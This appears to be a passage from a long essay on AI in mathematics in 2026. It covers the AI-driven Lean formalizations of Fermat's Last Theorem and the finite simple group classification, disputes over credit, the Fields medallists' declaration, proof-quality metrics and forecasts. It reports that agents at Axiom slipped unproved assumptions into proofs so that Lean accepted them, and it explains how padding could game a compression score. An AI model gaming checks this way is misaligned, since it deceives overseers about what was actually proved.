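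The agents were much worse at estimating how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients, but they finished the part they needed at about 9:40 that evening. Another step, estimated at weeks, took two hours and sixteen minutes because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. They also underestimated some work. One lemma labelled as a few days' work turned out to need a theorem by Kenneth Ribet, which they estimated would take months.

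No one could have judged the remaining work by counting proved theorems, either. The total passed 10,000 on the sixth day, but two of the deepest parts, including Ribet's theorem, were not finished until the same minute as Fermat's Last Theorem.

Prove2Me compiles each proof separately, so in principle two cards could both have been marked "proved" when agents had only proved each from the other. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning, and built them as a single Lean project the day after. It then ran comparator, which confirmed that the theorem had the intended statement, and nanoda, which accepted the proof.

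The proof is about 13 million lines long, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. About two weeks later, Claude itself estimated that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated one in another file word for word, and that a fifth of the lines were copies. Moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 required individual repairs to 5,672 proof files, or 19 per cent of them. The proof establishes the famous theorems it relies on only in the special cases it needs, so other mathematicians can't cite it for the general versions.

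The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* contrasts the eleven days with Buzzard's five-year grant. The comparison is a little unfair to Buzzard, whose project aims for general results that people can read and reuse. His project for now assumes theorems known by the late 1980s, whereas Claude's proof assumes only Lean's standard axioms, but Claude's proof could not go into Mathlib in its present form.

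### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

The published proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a Lean version in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people, eight for mathematics and 26 for engineering, including four for both.

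*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (机器之心, 2026) reports that the project team drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks on 1 October, and that agents began claiming tasks the next day. Some agents split theorems into smaller parts, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs or reviewed statements.

Some agents soon began proving easier theorems than the ones they had been given. An agent would add an unproved assumption, derive the required conclusion from it, and submit a proof that Lean accepted. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions. A different problem appeared on 13 October, when dozens of agents wrote code all day but the project completed only one intermediate goal. The remaining tasks were so large that agents could keep proving things without knowing whether they were making progress. People broke the tasks into smaller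 ones and told the agents to explain how each small proof would contribute to the final result.

The 24 days also leave out earlier work. About 1.2 million lines came from a project called Qiuzhen-CFSG, presumably the work of a group at Tsinghua University that includes students from its Qiuzhen College. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that the group's own AI system had spent about seven months on four of the classification's theorems, writing 994,000 lines by August. One of the four, the odd-order theorem, had taken 15 people six years to formalize before AI.

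Most of the errors that Axiom found in the published proof were typographical mistakes, errors in tables and missing assumptions. Another 34 problems needed more attention. For example, a lemma in a 2004 work by Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith stated that two quantities were equal, but an agent found a case in which one was half the other. A true inequality could replace the equation, but a later argument had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

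The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to identify a group from part of its internal structure. Walter had assumed that a certain operation on groups from one family always produces groups in that family, and an agent found a counterexample. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and a theory Solomon proposed in 1976 provided the key idea for a new argument. Agents then stated and proved a new theorem to complete it. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that doesn't need the new theorem.

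### Finding proofs compared with formalizing them

| Project | Starting point | Reported effort | Output | Lean code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Open problems | About $2,000 in tokens for all ten solutions | Ten results, 249 pages | All ten |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 problems | Mostly a single prompt | 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | Some code with about 45% of manuscripts |
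| Anthropic, Fermat's Last Theorem | Published proof | 11 days, dozens of agents, about 6 billion output tokens | 29,511 theorems, 13 million lines | Complete |
| Axiom Math, finite simple groups | Published proof, about 15,000 pages | 24 days, dozens of agents, 31 credited people | 2.05 million definitions and theorems, 43.1 million lines | Complete |

Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, which was already proved, probably cost much more than proving the new theorems, because it required far more writing. Six billion output tokens would cost $2,000 only at 33 cents per million, far less than leading models charge. A new argument may need only a few pages that build on existing literature, but a Lean proof can use a published result only after somebody has formalized it. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents had to formalize whole areas of number theory that Mathlib lacked.

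New results can still be expensive. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to search for weaknesses in cryptography, with prompts that told Claude not to look for "low hanging fruit". Formalization can be cheap when the groundwork exists. Anthropic researchers with three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

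The two kinds of project also fail differently. A formalization starts with a plan, so people can divide the work among many agents, and every proved lemma remains useful if the plan is sound. Most of the difficulty lies in coordination, which is why a change of platform could turn Anthropic's failures into a success. An open problem comes with no such plan. In October, OpenAI tried thousands of problems and published results where the model made progress, but it released nothing for about nine in ten.

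The Next Web reports that Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but a great deal about formalization. That seems right, since mathematicians had accepted the original proof for three decades. It is less true of the work on finite simple groups, where Axiom had to repair the published argument and needed, or believed it needed, new mathematics to complete the formal proof.

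### The work that people still did

The projects automated different parts of the work, so no single one shows how much people still had to do.

- **Choosing problems.** People chose the targets in all four projects. Within the Fermat project, agents used the graph of unproved statements to decide what to prove next.
- **Setting up libraries and definitions.** AI now does much of this. Claude agents defined many of the objects that the Fermat proof needed, and in November Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a 16-million-line library made from a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. But all of this builds on Mathlib, which people wrote over nine years.
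- **Steering agents.** Anthropic came close to automating this once it had found a suitable platform. At Axiom, people reorganized the work when it stalled and called in outside experts.
- **Selecting results.** OpenAI describes its ten August results as a "selection" and does not explain how it made it. The formalization projects had no need to select, because people had fixed the theorem in advance and the kernel could tell when the agents had proved it.
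- **Preparing manuscripts.** People did this with Astra's help in August, while Retraction Watch attributes the October manuscripts to the model. Axiom still had people write the articles for its earlier results, five of which leading journals had accepted by May, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).
- **Confirming statements.** AxiomProver, the company's system, can translate a prose problem into Lean, and Claude agents checked one another's lemmas. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people had to confirm only one line. The classification depends on thousands of lines of definitions, and 机器之心 notes that Axiom's code repository lists its review as the team's own assessment.

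Nobody had automated the decision about what a library should look like, and this may matter more as the amount of code grows. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are optimistic about AI but "deeply concerned" by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. The repetition in the Fermat files shows one way this could happen. A kernel accepts the same lemma in 300 files, but anyone who wants to improve the lemma has to find and change all 300 copies.

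### What the companies did not disclose

Anthropic used an internal research model that it calls roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. It reported output tokens but not the price or how much text the agents read, which must be a great deal on a project of this kind. Failed attempts contributed about 7 per cent of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, according to Anthropic. That figure doesn't show how much those attempts cost, since most of what the agents wrote may have been discarded.

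Axiom used a changing mixture of models and has not named them, so outsiders can't tell how much of its success came from AxiomProver and how much from whichever general models were best in October. The same run with weaker models might have needed far more help from the 31 people, or might not have finished.

The success rate for OpenAI's October release depends on which 4,000 problems the company included and how generously it counted progress. A list with many neglected problems would produce a higher rate than a list of famous ones. There is no success rate for August. Willison was wrong about the price per problem, but also asked how many problems OpenAI had paid for without getting a solution, and OpenAI did not give that number in its announcement.

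## Why a new and valuable proof cannot be specified in advance

In all four of the large projects of 2026, people chose what the AI systems should prove. A company could instead ask a system to find a new theorem worth having, but a program can test only part of that request:

- A proof is valid if a kernel accepts it as a proof of a given statement. The answer depends only on the statement, the proof and the rules of the logic, and it will be the same in a hundred years.
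- A proof is new if nobody had found it before. That depends on everything mathematicians have written, including in forgotten journals. One old paper can show that a proof isn't new, but no search can establish that it is.
- A result is worth having if it helps people understand something they care about. Mathematicians disagree about this, and their views change.

Novelty alone is easy to produce. If a computer multiplies two random 40-digit numbers, Lean can certify the answer, and the equation has almost certainly never appeared in print, but no journal would publish it.

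### A fixed statement leaves the ideas open

Even when the statement to prove is given, nobody knows in advance which ideas the proof will use. Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only whole numbers and their powers, but Wiles's proof is largely about elliptic curves and modular forms. Nobody in Fermat's time could have listed the steps to try, because mathematicians had not yet defined most of the objects involved.

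A search cannot always avoid detours through lemmas because, as Statman and Orevkov showed, a proof without lemmas can be enormously longer. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) recounts an extreme example that the philosopher George Boolos published in 1984. The proof fits on a few pages with a handful of lemmas, but without them it would be too long to write down in the physical universe. Lemmas may also need new definitions, which somebody has to invent.

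AI systems can now do some of this. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model used ideas from algebraic number theory that no one had successfully applied to the problem.

The October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, calls the proof's central method for encoding information "completely new" and "alien craziness", but still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist. If someone had listed the expected lemmas in advance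 and rewarded a system for proving them, they would have been rewarding a different proof.

### Open problems with old solutions

Companies test their systems on a catalogue of Erdős problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in early 2023. He began collecting the problems on a website because he found it hard to remember which ones people had solved. Erdős had scattered them over more than 1,000 papers and sometimes worded them ambiguously, so Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version of each.

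On such a list, "open" means that the maintainers know of no solution. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier.

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. It was the second time this had happened to Barreto, who asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

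In January a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to go through 700 conjectures from the list that were labelled "open", solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. AI is evidently useful for correcting the labels as well as for solving the problems. But a search can miss a paper that proves the same result in another field's vocabulary, or a general theorem that implies the answer in one line.

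A result can also stop being new within days. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, mentions three groups that produced very similar proofs of one conjecture at almost the same time, two of which said that AI had found theirs. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, and after Levent Alpöge posted it, an internal OpenAI model replicated it. Litt thinks such duplicates are useful mainly for showing that existing models can solve the problem.

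### A new theorem with an uncited argument

A theorem may be new even if part of its proof is not. One of OpenAI's ten results from August is a better upper limit on how densely equal spheres can fill a space of very many dimensions. The proof applies the Mellin transform, a standard way of rewriting functions, to the special functions used to derive such limits. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, was "deeply impressed" by the result but objected to OpenAI presenting this step as the first new idea.

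In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026), dated two days after the announcement, Miller points out that the step already appears prominently in a 2016 paper that OpenAI had not cited. The paper was the first Google result for the obvious terms until OpenAI's own document overtook it an hour later. Miller wrote the 2016 paper with a collaborator, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

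Miller concludes that the model must have learned the step from that paper. This is plausible, but the resemblance doesn't prove it, since a model capable of the rest of the argument might have reinvented the step. Referees would expect a human author to cite the earlier paper in either case, so the distinction hardly matters for credit. Miller stopped reading after two pages, so his note doesn't show how common the problem is. As of mid-August, OpenAI had not replied to him, though a spokesperson told Scientific American that the company planned small updates to the paper.

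Another of the ten results, on sofic groups, drew a similar complaint. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. OpenAI's model constructed the first group known not to be sofic. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some of his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from other people's papers of 2016 and 2019. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest attributes that earlier work to its researcher Gábor Kun and to Kun with Andreas Thom. Thom himself called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

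Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and mainly blamed the publicity. The announcement had said that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but OpenAI later changed that claim. All ten results came with Lean code, but Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a lemma is original or borrowed.

### Solving problems and understanding them

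*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) cites a 1994 essay in which the Fields medalist William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding. He thought "How do mathematicians prove theorems?" was the wrong question to ask about the profession. In the 1970s he had proved a string of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote that other mathematicians then left the subject because they heard he was solving its open problems, although he thought many interesting questions remained.

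On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration that applies this view to AI. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) accepts that AI can now solve major open problems, but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could read the proof in a textbook. The medallists fear that companies rushing to announce solutions leave no time for this, and that mass production of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground". More than 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days.

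Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not sign. But *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) opens with an example of what an unsolved problem can teach. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes, and took differences between neighbouring numbers again and again:

```
cubes:                1    8    27    64    125
differences:            7    19    37    61
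differences again:        12    18    24
and again:                   6     6
```

The boy found that nth powers always lead to the constant n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He never came close to proving Fermat's theorem, but says he learned a lot from trying. If he had been able to look up a finished proof, he might not have tried.

The declaration annoyed some people who agreed with its premise. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the researcher Levent Doğan accepts that understanding is the point, but notes that universities have rewarded producing papers for decades. He writes that it would be strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for efficiently doing what they reward. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, replies that understanding was always partial, since mathematicians routinely rely on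 theorems they have not worked through, and no individual could fully understand the classification of finite simple groups. That is true, but in the past somebody had understood each part of a proof when it was written, and a proof by AI may not have had even one reader who understood it.

Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, explains why theorem counts cannot define the goal of automating mathematics. A computer could start from the axioms and apply the rules forever, and it could "solve open problems" by first conjecturing every statement in alphabetical order. Nobody regards either procedure as automating mathematics. Litt's goals are to produce and understand high-quality mathematics and to train high-quality mathematicians, and he adds that the community's idea of quality has changed dramatically over time.

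Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that setting the goal is part of a mathematician's job. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026), he defends "moving the goalposts" when proofs become easy to produce. He writes that if someone invented alchemy, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating when the price of gold collapsed. In his view, a machine can help people explore and evaluate, but it cannot decide what matters to them.

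### The case for solutions that nobody understands yet

Scott Aaronson gives the strongest reply to critics who want the companies to leave open problems alone. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson imagines G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of strange new identities. He argues that mathematical problems are open to anyone, "even a hated corporation", and that critics have not explained how the public would benefit if the companies held back.

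Some critics had also asked what the results were good for. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of them, but he had no doubt that once people understood the ideas in the papers, they would do all sorts of new things with them, some of practical value.

Later work that builds on AI proofs supports him, at least for the best results. OpenAI lists five papers that followed from the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances, and in one of them Bloom and three others refuted another well-known conjecture for real numbers. The first non-sofic group also led to further work. According to MathWorld, Kun and Thom strengthened part of the argument, and Fournier-Facio, who had criticized OpenAI's publicity, constructed a non-sofic group with further properties.

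This answers the charge that such solutions are worthless, but it doesn't address the medallists' worry about pace. In each case, experts took the time to work through one argument and improve it. In October, 372 results were released at once, and a day later it seemed to Aaronson that almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games Conjecture proof so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI. Aaronson also wants to keep human understanding central to mathematics, so he and the medallists disagree more about whether a proof that nobody understands yet does harm than about what a proof is for.

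### How AI-written proofs differ from people's

If mathematicians value understanding, it would help to measure something closer to it than the number of solved problems. Safal Aryal made the most careful attempt so far by comparing 96 randomly chosen projects, out of the 524 in OpenAI's library, with Mathlib. Aryal also compared them with two research efforts that people had written in Lean, because Mathlib's reviewers polish its proofs in ways that few other projects can match.

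The main measurements are about intermediate claims, which a writer introduces in Lean with `have`:

```lean
theorem even_example (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) :
    Even (m * n + m) := by
  have hmn : Even (m * n) := hm.mul_right n
  exact hmn.add hm
```

Here the proof uses `hmn`, the fact that m × n is even, only once. One could delete the `have` line and put `(hm.mul_right n)` in place of `hmn` at the end. Stating a claim separately and using it only once makes the proof term that the kernel checks two steps longer, in Aryal's accounting. If a claim has a 10-step proof and is used three times, stating it separately makes the term 16 steps shorter, because the 10 steps appear only once.

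Aryal also asked how much of the possible shortening each proof achieves. Suppose a proof has 400 steps when every claim is written out in full wherever it is used. The author's useful claims reduce it to 200 steps, halving the length once. Naming every repeated piece would reduce it to 100, halving the length twice. Counted in halvings, the author has achieved half of the available compression.

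| Measure | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs measured | 143,448 | 3,195 | 25,928 |
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| Proofs that their intermediate claims make longer | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Available compression realized | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, in proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

"Automation" means tactics such as `ring` that generate long stretches of the proof term. No author can name a repeated piece inside such a stretch, so the last row is the fairer comparison, and OpenAI's proofs still do worse there.

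These differences are real but easy to exaggerate. The 40 per cent and 13 per cent differ mainly because OpenAI's model states intermediate claims much more often. Among proofs that contain such claims, the claims lengthen about 85 per cent of OpenAI's and about 76 per cent of Mathlib's. The compression is also small. Averaged over proofs, the claims could save about 2 per cent of the length in both sets, out of a possible 8 per cent in OpenAI's and 3 per cent in Mathlib's.

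Aryal also compared the mix of proof steps in OpenAI's projects with the mix in Mathlib, after removing names and other details that depend on the theorem. The two mixes differed 5.8 times as much as random samples of Mathlib differ from the rest of the library. The ratio was still between 3.4 and 3.9 when each call to automation counted as a single step, whether or not Aryal also excluded routine rewriting. This comparison did not control for subject matter, so some of the difference may only mean that OpenAI's projects are about different mathematics.

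Several first impressions turned out to be wrong or misleading:

- OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's, with a median of 27 steps against 18.5, but mostly because they call more automation. The human research projects have a median of 29.
- OpenAI's proofs leave more assumptions unused than Mathlib's do, but so do the human research projects.
- OpenAI's source code looks unusual to a simple language model trained on Mathlib, but three quarters of the difference comes from the names of lemmas, assumptions and definitions.
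- Among the first 67 projects, OpenAI seemed to gain more than Mathlib from reusing its own lemmas. With 94 projects, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

One check seemed to show that more than half of the relevant Mathlib proofs violated a theorem of logic, which is impossible. Aryal traced this result to two errors in the measuring program's code.

More fundamentally, the method counts two pieces as repeated only if they are identical, so it cannot detect general lemmas that apply to many different cases, which are what mathematicians mostly value. It also treats any claim used only once as waste, although such claims make up 74 per cent of the intermediate claims in Mathlib and may help a reader follow the argument. Aryal says that the figures describe the proofs, not the worth of their conclusions.

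### What happens when a measurement becomes a target

Developers already train systems to improve several of these quantities. Aryal cites ProofOptimizer, a model that more than halves the length of AI-written proofs on competition benchmarks. Lean makes this fairly safe because it rejects any shortened proof that no longer works. But the shortest proof is often a single dense line, and a system can also shorten a proof by leaving more of the steps to automation, which doesn't explain them to the reader.

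The share of compression realized would be a worse target, because a system could raise it by adding padding. Take the proof that has 400 steps when written out in full, 200 with the author's claims, and 100 at best. Now add a pointless argument of 1,000 steps, state it once as a claim and use it ten times:

| | Before padding | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full | 400 steps | 10,400 steps |
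| With the author's claims | 200 steps | 1,211 steps |
| With every useful claim | 100 steps | 1,111 steps |
| Available compression realized | 50% | 96% |

The proof is six times as long and no better, but its score has almost doubled. A developer could penalize length, but a system optimized hard enough would then search for another way to raise the score. Mathlib scores well because people wrote and edited it for other reasons, so its score is no evidence that a system trained to maximize the score would write proofs like Mathlib's.

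Famous open problems have become a target of the same sort. When only people could solve them, a solution was good evidence of new understanding, which is partly why companies adopted them as a benchmark. The medallists complain that the benchmark now rewards solutions without the understanding. No measure computed from the text of a proof can fully fix this problem, because the same text may give one reader new understanding and another none.

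### AI conjectures and AI judges of interest

The remaining possibility is to have AI choose the questions. Computers have proposed conjectures since at least the 1980s, when Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti suggested inequalities about networks. It kept an inequality only if it held for every stored example and improved on the earlier conjectures for at least one example. Mathematicians including Erdős worked on these conjectures. The program could easily apply its rule for keeping inequalities, but Fajtlowicz had chosen which quantities it compared.

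More recent systems mostly propose statements to train provers. In 2025 Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma had one language model act as both conjecturer and prover, and trained the conjecturer on statements that the prover could only just prove. This produces a steady supply of exercises at the right level. But difficulty is a poor substitute for interest, since some problems, such as factorizing a large random number, are hard but uninteresting.

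Also in 2025, George Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write small programs that score how interesting a mathematical concept is. They judged each program by how well it guided a search towards known parts of elementary number theory and algebra. This test has a clear answer only because people had already decided that those concepts were worth having. It can't show whether a new concept with a high score would be equally useful.

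Models can also directly rate how interesting a problem is. In 2025, Shubhra Mishra and colleagues compared models' ratings of mathematical problems with people's. Many models' ratings broadly agreed with people's, but they did not reproduce the spread of human opinion, and the reasons the models gave matched people's only weakly. Newer models may do better.

An AI-made ranking of open problems is already used to measure AI results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI. They judge at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal. A model can probably rank famous problems well because mathematicians have written a great deal about which ones matter, but no such record exists for a conjecture that a machine has just generated.

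Braverman's principle does not rule out better predictions. A model might learn to forecast which results mathematicians will still be discussing in ten years, and a good forecast would help anyone deciding where to spend computing time. But checking the forecast would take ten years and require mathematicians to read the results. Litt reports that some people already produce several short papers a day by having an AI system pick conjectures, resolve them and check the work. In his pessimistic scenario for 2027, hardly anyone reads such papers, including the people who put their names on them.

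## Why progress in automated proof has been hard to forecast

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They were decades too early. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Clay Institute's Millennium problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI settled the Clay Institute's version of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so that answer was about 28 years too late.

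### Forecasts and outcomes

The best-documented forecasts concern a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In late 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden leaps, looked for an event on which their forecasts differed. Christiano, who expected smooth progress, put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. Two AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, so the outcome favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in 2022, "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, did worse than specialists.

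In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. One of the tests was FrontierMath, a set of very hard, research-level math problems with known answers from the research group Epoch AI. Todd expected faster progress on it than most of the forecasting panel he had joined, but actual progress was still much faster than he predicted.

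In an early 2026 interview with Epoch AI, the number theorist Daniel Litt judged that the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as easy or medium Olympiad problems. He thought that within a year AI might resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures, meaning ones that someone had stated in print and, ideally, spent a few hours on.

| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
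| Olympiad gold by 2025: Christiano | Late 2021 | Under 8% | July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025: Yudkowsky | Late 2021 | At least 16% | July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold: specialists | 2022 | 8.6% by 2025, median date 2030 | July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold: superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% by 2025, median date 2035 | July 2025 |
| FrontierMath score: Todd | August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
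| Unsolved problem like a Millennium problem: AI researchers | December 2024 | Median about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Open conjectures: Litt | Early 2026 | Mildly interesting ones within a year | Famous ones from May 2026 |

Litt's forecast came true but was much too weak. Epoch AI was in a similar position when it launched a benchmark of unsolved problems early in 2026. It predicted in its *FrontierMath* announcement that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved, but the models it tried showed little promise on the benchmark and sometimes gave up after identifying a problem as open.

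Todd gave a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by December 2027, and now calls that estimate "woefully off". A few people did better, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this sort of progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy". Todd thinks leaders of AI companies were generally somewhat too optimistic, but closer than anyone else.

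Todd's scoring is biased toward finding forecasts too slow, because he published it in October 2026 and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. By October, such a forecast could already have proved too slow, but it could not yet have proved too fast. His own forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out to have been too fast. This bias doesn't affect the mathematics results, because AI had already passed those forecasts by a wide margin.

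### 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems

The most complete count of famous problems is djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on 2 December 2026. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

A forecaster who relied on the historical rate would have expected almost nothing. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and estimated that they have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half are still open a century after someone poses them. For 100 open problems, this gives:

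```
expected solutions in 34 years:    100 × (1 − 2^(−34/100))   ≈ 21
expected solutions in 6 months:    100 × (1 − 2^(−0.5/100))  ≈ 0.35
```

The first figure fits djbinder's count for 1992 to 2025, which was below 32, although the two are based on different lists. The second figure is about one-ninetieth of the actual number.

Counting mentions favours problems with well-known names, which need not be deep. If a list contains both the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization, proving the generalization removes both. The 32 include problems that people solved with heavy use of AI, so the total doesn't measure what AI can do alone. Some of the proofs are only weeks old, and mathematicians may still find errors in those without Lean code. But even if half of the 32 turned out to be wrong or double-counted, the remaining 16 would be four times the old record for a whole year.

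ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which Leech and colleagues used, ranks problems by having language models compare pairs of them for importance, instead of relying on mentions. The models were trained on the same literature, though, so the two rankings are not independent.

### A problem's difficulty becomes clear afterwards

Mathematicians are poor at judging how hard an unsolved problem is. When Epoch AI asked the contributors to its benchmark how long the best-suited mathematician would need for an even chance of solving their problem, the answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. The contributors warned that these guesses might be "no better than noise". Thomas Bloom, who helped choose the problems, points out in his commentary for Epoch AI that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty, and that they tend to realize this when somebody finds a short,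 elegant proof.

Litt told Epoch AI that the best time to judge a problem's difficulty may be after it has been solved, when one can look at the structure of the proof. He added that this is a little dangerous, because it tempts people to conclude that whatever a model has just solved can't have been very hard.

It is equally hard to know in advance what kind of idea a problem needs. As of July 2026, in Epoch AI's judgement, even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and nobody could say which remaining problems would require new theory. So a forecaster who believed that AI could recombine old ideas but not invent new ones would not have known which problems AI would be unable to solve.

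### Nothing measures the distance left

The Riemann hypothesis seems to have a built-in measure of progress. The nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge that gets narrower further up the strip. Then OpenAI released a 199-page proof that no zero has real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no nontrivial zero has real part below 1/8 either, so the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip.

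The result astonished experts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had thought it was "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that no one had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

The width of the cleared strip is useful for estimating how evenly the primes are spread, but it gave no indication of how much longer the search would take. Judged by that width, three quarters of the work remained in October, yet a different company released the full proof 45 days later.

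Such forecasts work for some mathematical questions. Litt gave Epoch AI the example of writing a given whole number as a sum of three cubes. Number theorists know roughly how much computing each case needs, so they can use the past growth of computing power to predict the year someone will solve it. Litt says these predictions are reasonably accurate. Nobody can make such an estimate for most conjectures, partly because there is no computable limit on how long a proof may have to be.

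### Unpublished failures and apparent jumps

Even without a measure of distance, outsiders could learn something from a record of failed attempts, but companies rarely publish one. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes a 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao complained that "Successes are announced and failures are not", and describes the result as "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also noted that the costs, the amount of human help and the overlap with earlier literature are often unclear.

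Estimates of OpenAI's success rate show how much information is missing. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that, for its ten results of August, the company had solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the conjectures it tried, which would mean it attempted at least 200. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 per cent. The October release implies a rate of 9.3 per cent, or 5.9 per cent counting only the problems that OpenAI claimed to have solved in full. These figures cover different sets of problems, so they don't contradict one another, but they can't show a trend either.

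Hidden failures can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose that a company makes 100 independent attempts at a problem with each new model, and that each model is ten times as likely as the last to succeed in a single attempt:

| Model | Chance per attempt | Average attempts per success | Chance of a proof in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1% |
| Second | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |
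| Third | 1% | 100 | 63% |
| Fourth | 10% | 10 | Over 99.9% |

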